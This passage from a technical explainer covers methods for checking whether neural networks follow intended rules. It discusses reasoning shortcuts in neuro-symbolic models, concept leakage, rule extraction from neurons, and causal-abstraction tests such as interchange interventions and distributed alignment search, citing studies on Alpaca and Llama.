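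How much a low dedicated score matters in practice also depends on how many conditions real rejected claims fail. Bench-Capon suggests that people mostly claim a benefit when they have some chance of getting it, so rejected claims might fail only one or two conditions. If so, real data would look more like the fail-one cases, and the ordinary test would make the network look better than it is. He considers this argument plausible but not conclusive, since it assumes that claimants understand the conditions.

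Conditions can also share variables, which makes them hard to test separately. In the tort-law rule, breaking a statutory duty can make an act unlawful, but it also adds the condition that the law was meant to prevent this kind of damage. Steging and colleagues had to leave out combinations that would have failed this second condition. A network could also pass every one-condition test but still mishandle people who fail two conditions at once, so the ordinary test is still necessary.

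The most serious limit is that somebody has to know the conditions, as Bench-Capon did for his invented benefit. For fields without a complete rule, Steging advises researchers to "test what you do know". For example, nobody can list everything that makes a face look happy, but we know that hair colour should not change the answer, and we can test that with edited photographs. A network that passes such a test may still get wrong the conditions that nobody thought of.

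Researchers can sometimes test a model's consistency without knowing the right answers. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) examines language models that judge whether a conversation breaks any of 57 rules, adapted from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. It compares a model's verdict on the whole set of rules with its verdicts on each rule separately, and finds that models are inconsistent. If a model decides that a conversation breaks rule 12 but not the set as a whole, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong, although consistent verdicts could also all be wrong.

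Most of these experiments also start from variables that already have names and values. A tort-law case records whether someone broke an unwritten rule of proper social conduct as yes or no, although a court might spend most of a trial on that question. A photograph of a mole has no variable for a blue-whitish veil, so a network has to recognise the veil before it can apply a rule about it.

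## Checking rules stated over learned concepts

One way to apply a rule about something like a blue-whitish veil is to split the network in two. The first part, the *concept extractor*, predicts named concepts from the image, and the second part computes the answer from those concepts. In a *neuro-symbolic predictor*, people supply the rule for the second part. A *concept bottleneck model* usually learns a simple classifier instead, such as a weighted sum of the concepts.

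Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey of the field, use a simplified driving task as their main example. The input is a photograph from a car's dashboard, and the rule is:

stop ⇔ pedestrian ∨ red light

where ⇔ means "exactly when" and ∨ means "or". Many of these systems calculate with probabilities. If the extractor gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2, and the system treats the two as independent, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

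Such a system follows the rule by construction, although some variants only penalise violations during training and can still break the rule afterwards. The main question is therefore whether the concepts match their names. Concept labels are expensive, so researchers often train these systems on the final labels alone. The training data then show when the car should stop, but not which photographs contain a pedestrian.

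### Reasoning shortcuts

Let g be the true concepts in an image, α(g) the concepts that the extractor reports, and β the rule. The extractor has a *reasoning shortcut* if it is wrong about at least one combination of concepts and the labels are still right throughout the training data:

α(g) ≠ g for some g, but β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

This version assumes the extractor always gives the same definite answer for the same true concepts. The full definition also covers extractors that spread their probability over several answers.

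The exclusive-or rule gives the simplest example. Suppose an image shows two binary digits, the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and the extractor inverts both:

| True concepts | True label | Reported concepts | Label from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Label accuracy is 100% and concept accuracy is 0%. More data of the same kind would not help, because the data already contains all four combinations.

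In the driving task, an extractor can confuse pedestrians with red lights. Given a photograph of a pedestrian at a green light, it reports a red light and no pedestrian, and the car correctly stops. An attribution map for "stop" could highlight the pedestrian, which is in the rule region, so the agreement score would also be high. But a passenger would be told that the car stopped for a red light when the light was green.

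The mistake becomes dangerous when the rule changes. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the extractor in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. The extractor would label a pedestrian as a red light, and the ambulance would drive on. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would have the same weakness, because it would cover the variable called "pedestrian", not actual pedestrians. The shortcut does no harm if people only need correct labels under the original rule and conditions.

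### When a rule allows shortcuts

Shortcuts are possible when several combinations of concepts lead to the same label. If M combinations share a label, an extractor that can learn any mapping may report any of the M for each of them, which gives M^M possibilities. We multiply these numbers over the labels and subtract 1 for the correct mapping. With every combination in the data:

- exclusive-or has two combinations for each label, so there are 2² × 2² − 1 = 15 shortcuts
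- the driving rule has three combinations for "stop" and one for "go", so there are 3³ × 1¹ − 1 = 26

Restricting the extractor reduces the number of shortcuts. If it has to read each binary digit separately, only the inversion in the table remains. If the label is also the sum of the digits instead of their exclusive-or, there are no shortcuts left, because inverting both digits in 0 + 0 would give 1 + 1, which is 2 instead of 0.

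Marconato and colleagues describe a test by Wang and colleagues for extractors that process every object in the same way. A rule passes if changing the concept value shared by all the objects always changes the label. The sum passes (two 0s make 0 and two 1s make 2), but exclusive-or fails because both pairs give 0. When a rule passes, a low label error limits the concept error, but only loosely. With k objects, the limit is proportional to the k-th root of the label error, so for two objects a label error 100 times smaller makes the limit only 10 times smaller.

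*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries, which are ways of exchanging concept values that still satisfy every constraint. The simplest symmetry is a swap of two values, such as 0 and 1 in the exclusive-or task. A rule that allows a swap always has shortcuts, but a rule can have shortcuts without allowing any swap. Suppose three images show the digits 0, 1 and 2, and the rule is that each digit is one more than the digit before it, with 0 following 2. The correct reading is (0, 1, 2), but (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) also satisfy the rule. No swap turns one of these readings into another. For example, exchanging 0 and 1 in the correct reading gives (1, 0, 2), which breaks the rule.

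One concept label is enough in that case, because fixing any digit determines the other two. Rules that split into separate parts can need more labels. Suppose four images show the digits 0 to 3, and the rules require the first and fourth digits to add up to 3, and the second and third to do the same. Eight readings satisfy these rules and use each digit once. Labeling the first image as 0 leaves two readings, and labeling the second image determines which is correct.

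Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a rule is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, a program can search for a second reading that satisfies the constraints. They did this for eight tasks from rsbench, a set of benchmarks for reasoning shortcuts, and each search took about half a second or less. The table gives the number of shortcuts for five of the tasks:

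| Task | Any reading allowed | Each concept value used exactly once |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR (exclusive-or) | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half (sums of the digits 0 to 4) | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (sums of two even or two odd digits) | 35 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (patterns of shapes) | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA (driving photographs) | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The last column can be too optimistic. The MNIST-Half constraints include 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network could satisfy both by reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. Ordinary training does not prevent the network from reading both 2 and 4 as 3.

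The counts for Kandinsky and BDD-OIA come from only a few made-up samples, so the full training data may allow fewer shortcuts. Even so, the repair of BDD-OIA is discouraging. The program removed the shortcuts by fixing one concept at a time to its correct value, and it needed 21 of these constraints for 21 concept outputs, so someone would have had to supply every correct value.

### When the network also learns the rule

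Without concept labels or a given rule, learned concepts have no names until people assign them after training. Swapping 0 and 1 in both binary digits is then harmless, because renaming the values corrects it. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) therefore accepts a solution if each learned concept matches one true concept, apart from such renaming, and the classifier compensates for it. It calls any other solution that fits the training data a *joint reasoning shortcut*.

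One example is a network that predicts whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, but never even–odd. The network can reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, and learn to subtract the second from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1, which match the training labels. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives 0 − 1 = −1, which isn't a valid label. If the correct rule is supplied, an extractor that reads the digits could still reduce them to 0 and 1, but the missing pairs would be labelled correctly because 0 + 1 is odd.

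Learning the rule greatly increases the number of possible shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues count the pairs of concept mapping and classifier that fit the data, then subtract the acceptable pairs. For exclusive-or with an unrestricted extractor, I get 168 pairs that fit. Eight are acceptable because they differ from the intended solution at most by swapping the two concepts or inverting either or both. That leaves 160 joint shortcuts, compared with 15 for the fixed rule.

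A network trained with concept labels could recognise every digit perfectly and still learn a wrong rule for even–odd pairs, because it never saw such a pair in training. In experiments by Bortolotti and colleagues, common remedies for ordinary reasoning shortcuts often failed to recover the intended concepts and classifier, even when combined. Because the classifier is separate, people can build a test set for it without new images by entering concept values directly, including combinations missing from the data.

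### Measured accuracy and remedies

If a test set has concept labels, the obvious check is to report concept accuracy beside label accuracy. In *Right for the Right Reasons: Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts via Prototypical Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Andolfi and Giunchiglia report that DeepProbLog, a widely used neuro-symbolic system, had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 4% for the digits in MNIST-EvenOdd and 25% for the concepts in Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of shapes. Random guesses among ten equally common digits would score about 10%, so the system was consistently wrong about the digits rather than unsure.

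Another measure, *concept collapse*, is the share of possible concept values that the extractor never uses. An extractor that reduces ten digits to 0 and 1 has a collapse of 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The inverted exclusive-or extractor has a collapse of 0, so this measure does not detect the inversion.

The survey by Marconato and colleagues compares many remedies. The results for four of them are:

| Remedy | Cost | Result |
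|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Labels for many images, and in the worst case for every combination of concepts | Removed all shortcuts on digit and shape tasks, but not on BDD-OIA |
| Several tasks that share concepts | Final labels for every task | Removed all shortcuts in digit arithmetic; not tested on the other tasks |
| Prototypes | As little as one labelled example per concept | Removed all shortcuts on digit and shape tasks, but not on BDD-OIA |
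| Uncertainty estimates | No concept labels, but typically five to ten extractors | Leaves the shortcuts in place but helps show which concepts they affect |

Extra tasks help only if they separate the remaining readings. Suppose the training data consist of the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2, and the extractor reads each digit separately. We can count the readings that fit different labels:

| Labels for the two pairs | Readings that fit |
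|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| Sum, product, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |

Marconato and colleagues say that the sum and product together leave only the correct reading. But neither depends on the order of the digits, so an extractor could still swap 4 with 5, or 3 with 2. Comparing the digits as well settles the order. More varied data can also rule out wrong readings, without more tasks. With only sums as labels, adding the pairs (5, 5) and (5, 3) leaves a single reading, because 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the 5 and the other sums then fix the rest.

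*Prototypes* use a few labelled examples to show the network what each concept looks like. The network turns every image into a vector z, and the prototype z_c for concept c is the average vector of its labelled examples. The probability of c depends on how close the image is to each prototype:

p(c) = exp(−‖z − z_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − z_k‖²), summed over all concepts k

If an image's squared distance is 1 from the prototype for "3" and 3 from the prototype for "8", and these are the only options, the probability of "3" is 0.88. Training on the final labels then has to move images relative to these fixed examples, which makes it harder to give a concept the wrong meaning. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's F1 score rose from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic.

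*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) combined prototypes with a search through the readings that fit each label. Digit accuracy was 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and 99% on small sudoku boards, compared with 27% and 32% for an earlier search method that used no labelled examples. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's approach did about as well with the same labelled examples, so the examples probably account for most of the improvement. Both tasks are favourable because images of the same digit look alike. Pedestrians in street scenes vary much more, and one photograph may not represent them well.

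Uncertainty estimates are useful when some shortcuts are unavoidable. A method called bears trains several extractors that all predict the labels well, and encourages them to use different concepts. One might report pedestrians as red lights, while another might report red lights as pedestrians. Averaging their predictions gives high uncertainty about both concepts and low uncertainty about green lights, on which the extractors agree. People can then focus their labelling on the uncertain concepts. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, though, because all the extractors could have learned the same shortcut.

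A single extractor often can't represent this kind of uncertainty. For the binary digits 1, 0, it should give equal probability to the correct reading and the inverted one. If it treats the digits as independent and gives each possible value a probability of 0.5, it also gives 0, 0 and 1, 1 a probability of 0.25 each, and the predicted label is no better than chance. An ensemble avoids this because each member can assign all its probability to one reading that produces the right label.

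### Concept leakage and the right part of the image

A concept's value can carry more information than its name implies, a problem known as *concept leakage*. Suppose that when a veil is present, an extractor gives "blue-whitish veil" a probability of 0.99 for photographs from a cancer clinic and 0.90 for those from a family doctor. Both values round to "yes", so the concept can still be perfectly accurate. But a learned classifier can use the difference to tell where the photograph came from, which may predict melanoma better than the veil does. Galván-López and colleagues note that concept bottleneck models remain prone to leakage when concept labels are scarce.

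There are several ways to look for it:

- Round the concept values to 0 or 1 before they reach the classifier. A drop in label accuracy suggests leakage, although some of the lost detail may have been reasonable doubt about a faint veil.
- Replace the predicted concepts with correct ones from an expert. If the classifier gets worse, it may have relied on something else in the original values, or it may simply be unused to values of exactly 0 and 1.
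- Take moles with the same true concepts and try to predict the clinic from the extractor's values. Success shows that the values contain information about the clinic, but not that the classifier uses it.

Rounding the concepts before applying a fixed rule removes the extra decimals, but the extractor can still recognise a concept by the wrong evidence. Suppose every green bee in the training photographs has pollen on its hind legs and no other bee does. Even if people had labelled every concept, the extractor could predict "pollen" from the colour of the head and still have perfect concept accuracy on similar photographs.

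The checks for ordinary networks also work on a single concept. We can compare an attribution map for "pollen" with an outline of the hind legs, though the map may again be unfaithful. Editing the photograph is a more direct check. Removing the pollen should lower the probability of "pollen", but changing the colour of the head should not. In the driving task, removing a pedestrian should lower the probability of "pedestrian" without changing that of "red light". If the probability of "red light" falls instead, the test has revealed the reasoning shortcut without needing any concept labels for training.

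Giving the extractor only the relevant part of the input can sometimes prevent the problem. Models for digit tasks often process each digit separately, so the prediction for one digit can't depend on the other. A street scene would first need an object detector or hand-drawn boxes, and mistakes at that stage would carry over to the concepts.

### Finding human features in an ordinary network

Most networks have no layer of named concepts, but researchers can look for neurons whose values predict a human feature. Feature-Guided Analysis does this with decision trees. People mark which images contain a feature, such as a pedestrian, and a program records the neurons' values for each image. It then fits a tree that predicts the feature from those values. Each path through the tree is a rule, for example:

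(neuron 15 ≤ 0.68) ∧ (neuron 9 ≤ 0.34) → feature present

A rule's *precision* is the share of images satisfying the rule that have the feature, and its *recall* is the share of images with the feature that satisfy the rule. For each feature, the method keeps only rules with 100% precision on the training images and picks the one with the highest recall.

Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, tried to replicate the original results. The code was not public and one of the networks belonged to Boeing, so they wrote their own version and tested it on handwritten digits and images of lymphoma, a blood cancer. The table gives averages on test images:

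| Study | Images | Precision | Recall | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Airport runways | 76.7% | 61.9% | 3.5 |
| Original | Street scenes | 74.3% | 32.1% | 18.1 |
| Replication | Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 60.3% | 23.4 |
| Replication | Lymphoma | 99.4% | 46.1% | 14.0 |

The replication's higher precision is less impressive than it looks, because most of its features were the classes the networks had learned to predict. For six of the ten digits, the published rule begins with a condition on the output neuron for that same digit. The rule for 5, for instance, first requires the network's score for 5 to be above 6.68, so it mostly confirms that an image is a 5 when the network strongly predicts a 5. The lymphoma test also left out every patch of tissue that an existing network could not classify with a score above 95%.

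The original study included features less related to the network's task, such as shadows and skid marks on a runway. Some of the rules for these features failed badly. The rule for "no skid marks" had 0% precision on the test images, although it had made no mistakes in training.

Low recall partly results from keeping one rule per feature, but it can also mean that the network has no single internal variable for that feature. Formica and colleagues defined "line" as the digits 1, 4 and 7, and the rule for "line" had a recall of 29%. A rule that recognised most images of just one of those digits would have about the same recall. They also found that the choice of network, training data and features strongly affected recall but hardly affected precision.

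Their program is based on Prophecy, a tool that can also try to prove rules about a network's output. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes how a solver searches for an input that satisfies the conditions on the neurons but gets a different label. If there is none, the rule holds throughout the region searched. If the solver finds one or runs out of time, the tool tries a smaller region, and may end up with a proof about a single example.

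A solver can't prove that a pattern of neurons means "pedestrian", because there is no formula for what a pedestrian looks like. Establishing that meaning still depends on labelled images. Even a rule with perfect precision and recall could consist of neurons that have no effect on the network's answer, and checking this requires changing their values.

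## Checking the rule's steps by intervening inside the network

Researchers can test a whole rule by changing neurons' values while the network is running, an approach called *causal abstraction*. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, divide it into three stages:

1. Write the rule as a small program with intermediate variables.
2. Propose where the network stores each variable.
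3. Test each place with interchange interventions.

In an interchange intervention, or *swap* for short, the *source* input supplies the internal state and the *base* input receives it.

### A swap in an addition network

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we suspect that it adds the first two before it adds the third:

P = a + b

output = P + c

The base input (1, 2, 3) gives 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), P is 9. If we run the program on the base but set P to 9, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. To make the same change in the network, we run it on the source and record the state at the place where we think it stores P. We then run it on the base and replace the state at that place with the recorded one. An output of 12 matches the program. An output of 6 would mean that the copied state made no difference, and 15, the answer for the source, would suggest that the place also carries information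 about c.

One match isn't much evidence, least of all with these numbers. Every number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so copying the sum of any two of them gives 12. A source of (4, 6, 9) separates the possibilities:

| Intermediate variable | Prediction with source (4, 5, 6) | Prediction with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |

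Geiger and colleagues contrast swaps with two weaker kinds of evidence. A probe, like the simple classifier that read gender from the hair networks' features, can find information that the network never uses. An attribution method gives each place in the network one importance score, which doesn't show what is stored there.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps that match the program:

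IIA = swaps where the network's output equals the program's prediction / all swaps tested

A network can answer every question correctly and still have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) below 100%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that is right on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. The program it is compared with has two intermediate variables, so there are 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 swaps. Six of them fail, which gives an IIA of 26/32 = 81.25%.

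Like the agreement scores for images, IIA needs a chance baseline. When the only answers are yes and no, the network's output after a swap can match the program's prediction by luck. If the program predicts that a swap will change nothing, even copying a state that has no effect on the output counts as a match.

### Variables spread over many units

A network may store P across many units that also store other things. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore uses *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which swaps only the part of the state that lies along certain directions:

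new state = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base)

Here h is the list of values at the chosen place, and the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. Suppose two units store P as their sum. P is 3 in the base state (2, 1) and 9 in the source state (4, 5). Swapping along the direction (1, 1)/√2 adds 3 to each base unit and gives (5, 4). The sum is now 9, as in the source, but the difference between the units is still 1, as in the base.

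A program learns R by gradient descent, adjusting the directions so that the outputs after swaps match the rule's predictions as closely as possible. It keeps the network's weights fixed. Because this search optimizes for agreement with the rule, the final score should come from swaps that the search did not use.

### The Alpaca price study

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a model with seven billion parameters, in *Interpretability at Scale*. Alpaca is long out of date, but the study is still a clear example of testing rival rules. The researchers told Alpaca to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, and it was right 85% of the time.

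Wu and colleagues wrote four programs, each of which would solve the task perfectly. The table gives each program's best IIA over all the layers and word positions tested, along with the approximate score for random directions:

| Program | Intermediate variable | Random directions | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Both boundaries | The same, and whether it is below the upper price | 0.50 | 0.86 |
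| Midpoint | The price halfway between the two | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bracket | The pair of prices | 0.60 | 0.72 |

In one of their swaps, the programs predict different answers. The base asks whether $1.50 is between $2.50 and $7.50, and the source asks whether $9.50 is between $3.50 and $8.50. Both answers are no. $9.50 is above the source's lower price, and $1.50 is below the base's upper price, so copying "above the lower price" from the source into the base should change the base's answer to yes. Copying the midpoint, the pair of prices, or the source's whole answer should leave it at no.

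The results favour separate checks of the two boundaries over the midpoint and bracket programs. They don't show that Alpaca checks only the lower boundary, because the program that does so is a less detailed version of the one that checks both. The comparison may also favour yes-or-no variables, since a midpoint can take hundreds of values and is probably harder to copy precisely.

The strongest support comes from tests under new conditions. Directions learned with one pair of prices scored 0.94 on that pair and 0.95 on a different one. When the researchers put irrelevant sentences before the instruction, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", the score was 0.83, almost the same as Alpaca's accuracy on those versions.

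They also ran the search on a network of the same design with random weights. The search found directions with an IIA of up to 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer (0.66). It even found directions that made the random network answer "dog" and "give". Under the new conditions, IIA fell to 0 for all of these directions. A search can evidently make a network produce behaviour it didn't have before, so a good score on familiar inputs is not enough.

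### Months, logic puzzles and lists

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a rule they did not expect in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents months in a circle, so it might move six steps around that circle. Or it might add 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. Both rules give the right answer.

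Copying states between tasks can test whether the model computes an ordinary sum before converting it to a month. Feucht and colleagues copied the state from the month question into an ordinary addition prompt. The state should stand for 2 if the model had already gone around the circle, and for 14 if it had followed the addition rule. The output was never a month, and in over 60% of cases it was the sum predicted by the addition rule or that sum plus 100. States for 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both correspond to March. In the other direction, copying the state from "6+8=" into a month question tended to produce February.

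This is good evidence against the circular rule, at least in the layer that combines the two inputs. The researchers trained DAS on each task separately, so it could not have been fitted to the swaps between tasks. But a match rate of about 60% leaves part of the behaviour unexplained, as does the tendency to add 100. When the model answered a month question wrongly, the copied state still gave the correct sum 63% of the time, so the mistake often came from converting the sum to a month.

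An intermediate score can hide a simple pattern. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained a small language model on a logic rule with three conditions:

output = (A ∧ B) ∨ C

One place in the network stored only C, although its IIA of about 0.78 made it seem to store the output. Li and colleagues discovered this by grouping the inputs according to which swaps worked between them. The groups differed in whether A ∧ B was true.

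We can check that this explains the score by calculating the expected IIA if each condition is true half the time, independently of the others. A swap that copies only C always matches when C is true in the source, because the output is then true anyway. When C is false in the source, the swap matches only if A ∧ B has the same value in both inputs, which happens with probability (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 0.625. The expected IIA is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 ≈ 0.81, even though the swap leaves out two of the three conditions.

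The same outputs could come from either (A ∧ B) ∨ C or (A ∨ C) ∧ (B ∨ C). The team then found a place in the network that stored A ∧ B almost perfectly, and only the first program uses that variable.

In a second experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read a list of ten facts, such as who filled a cup, and answered a question about one of them. The proposed program stores the fact's position in the list and uses it to look up the answer. This program described the model well for facts near the start and at the end of the list, but not for those in the middle. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) had explained this pattern by combining position with two other ways of finding the answer, and the combined program predicted the model's output probabilities almost perfectly. A rule can describe the network's steps well for only some inputs, and an overall IIA does not show which ones.

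Grouping can also make a result look better than it is. In a third experiment, the team looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's state that holds a city's language. IIA on new cities was 14.3%, but it was around 98% within groups dominated by a single language, English or Spanish. Copying "English" from one English-speaking city to another should change nothing, so a swap with no effect would also score well within these groups.

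### When a flexible mapping does the work

DAS assumes that a variable lies along straight directions in the network's state, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the mapping between the network's states and the program's variables can be any reversible function, almost any program fits almost any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every output is reachable from every layer.

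The proof assumes that every input produces a different internal state. A flexible enough mapping can then recover the input from the state and calculate the program's variables itself. After a swap, it can produce a state that makes the later layers give the program's answer, so the mapping does the reasoning that we wanted to find in the network.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The program stores whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With non-linear mappings, IIA reached 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

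The theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that it will work on new inputs. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a mapping that worked for the random network. The trained network still had perfect IIA with a non-linear mapping and fairly high IIA with a linear one. The original test used new sentences but repeated the names from training, so held-out inputs can still be too similar to the training inputs to test whether a mapping generalizes.

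Limiting the mapping helps as well. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use one of two programs for the same rule, where p, q and r each say whether two inputs are equal:

program 1: (p ∧ q) ∨ (q ∧ r)

program 2: q ∧ (p ∨ r)

This makes it possible to check the method against a known answer. With linear mappings, from the second layer on, the approximate scores were:

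| Network trained to use | IIA for program 1 | IIA for program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Program 2 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

With non-linear mappings, both programs scored close to 1 on both networks, so the test could no longer tell them apart.

These results are a good reason to prefer linear mappings, but linear mappings can also mislead. They miss variables that a network stores in a curved form, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a mapping should be. They also note that even linear mappings sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy, which may mean the mapping has learned part of the task. Alpaca's score of 0.90 could be an example, since the model was right only 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest instead that a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state.

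### Several programs can fit one network

Even without a flexible mapping, more than one program may get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to search through the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed exclusive-or. There are many ways to build exclusive-or from simpler steps, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". The researchers tested two candidate programs and found 159 ways of placing them in the network with perfect IIA, including at least one for each program.

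Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement. The median number of perfect placements rose from 8 in networks with two units per hidden layer to 3,700 in networks with five. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks.

This resembles the problem of reasoning shortcuts, where several readings of the concepts fit the same labels. Here all the candidates already have perfect scores, so IIA cannot distinguish between them. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also consider a looser standard that would accept several explanations if each predicts what the network will do and helps people control it.

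That answer is reasonable for someone who wants to change the network's behaviour, but less satisfactory for checking a rule. Showing that the network uses a program is very different from showing that the program is one of thousands that fit. It is unclear how far the numbers apply to large models. An exclusive-or has only four combinations of inputs, so a wrong program has few chances to fail. Larger tasks may give it more, but a large network also has far more places to search for a program that fits.

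### Swaps that create unusual states

A swap can produce a state the network would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all normal states for one class lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2 from the origin and so outside that region. They also found that three common methods, including the version of DAS that Wu and colleagues used, moved real networks away from their normal states.

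Such a state can make a swap succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows this with a network of three hidden units. We can reproduce the effect with these values for an input x:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output is always x, and all of it comes from h₃. The first unit varies but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it varied, but it is always 0. With a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 5, swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap seems to show that the first two units carry x to the output, although neither normally affects it.

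The paper's check is to remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and repeat the swap. In this example, only h₂ remains. It is 0 in both inputs, so the second swap leaves the output at 1, which exposes the problem.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) responds that even sensible explanations can count as illusions under Makelov et al.'s definition. It attributes the cases found in real models to the way Makelov et al. trained and evaluated their directions. Grant and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that an unusual state is harmless if the later layers ignore what is unusual about it, but harmful if it activates a hidden pathway. They repeated the Alpaca set-up with an extra training term that keeps the swapped states closer to normal ones, and accuracy stayed the same. This makes the Alpaca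 result less likely to depend on unusual states, but doesn't rule this out.

A further check is to copy the whole state at the same place, which involves no learning. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that directions learned by DAS often change the output more than the whole state does. For film reviews in one small model, swapping a single direction just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the entire review. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up:

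effect of the direction + effect of the rest = effect of the whole state

If the whole state has an effect of 1 and the direction has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of −2. The direction is therefore not a purer version of the variable. The search found it because the usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only that objective. IIA can miss the excess because it measures whether the answer switched, not the size of the effect.

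This check is simplest when the program predicts the source's own answer. In the addition example, copying everything from (4, 5, 6) would give 15, so we would learn little from it about a prediction of 12. If the source is (4, 5, 3) instead, P is still 9 and the source's own answer is 12, which matches the prediction.

### What a high score supports

Four results together make it reasonable to conclude that, for inputs like those tested, the network stores a variable at the tested place and uses it much as the program does: a linear mapping has a high IIA on inputs that differ meaningfully from those used to find it, the same search fails on a random network, rival programs score clearly lower, and the learned swap doesn't have a larger effect than copying the whole state. Neither an attribution map nor a dedicated test set can provide this evidence for the step claim. Other programs might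 still fit equally well, especially ones that nobody thought to test.

A low score is weaker evidence because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the network may store the variable in a form the search cannot find, or follow a program that is not on the list.

For the seven-point checklist, we could look for a variable in the network that represents the blue-whitish veil. The base would be a mole with only irregular dots, which scores 1 point, and the source would be a mole with only a veil, which scores 2. Neither is suspicious. Copying the veil variable from the source into the base should raise the base's score to 3 and change the answer to "suspicious". The answer would not change if we copied the source's whole answer instead, or if the network gave the veil only 1 point. If such swaps worked on new photographs, they would support the claim that the network adds the veil to the other findings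 with about the right weight. They would not show that the variable responds to real veils, so we would still have to test that separately.

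## Training a network to agree with the rule

If a network relies on the wrong evidence, it can be trained to agree with the rule, by training it to produce both the right answer and an attribution map that matches the rule region. This sometimes works, but the agreement score is then no longer independent evidence about the network, because training has optimised it.

### Penalties for using the wrong region

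Ordinary training reduces a number called the *loss*, which measures the error in the network's answers. Explanation-based training adds a penalty:

loss = classification error + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If it is too low, the penalty has no effect, and if it is too high, the network may reduce the penalty but give less accurate answers.

The "right for the right reasons" loss (RRR) of Ross and colleagues penalises input gradients outside the rule region. For two classes with probabilities p₀ and p₁, the penalty is:

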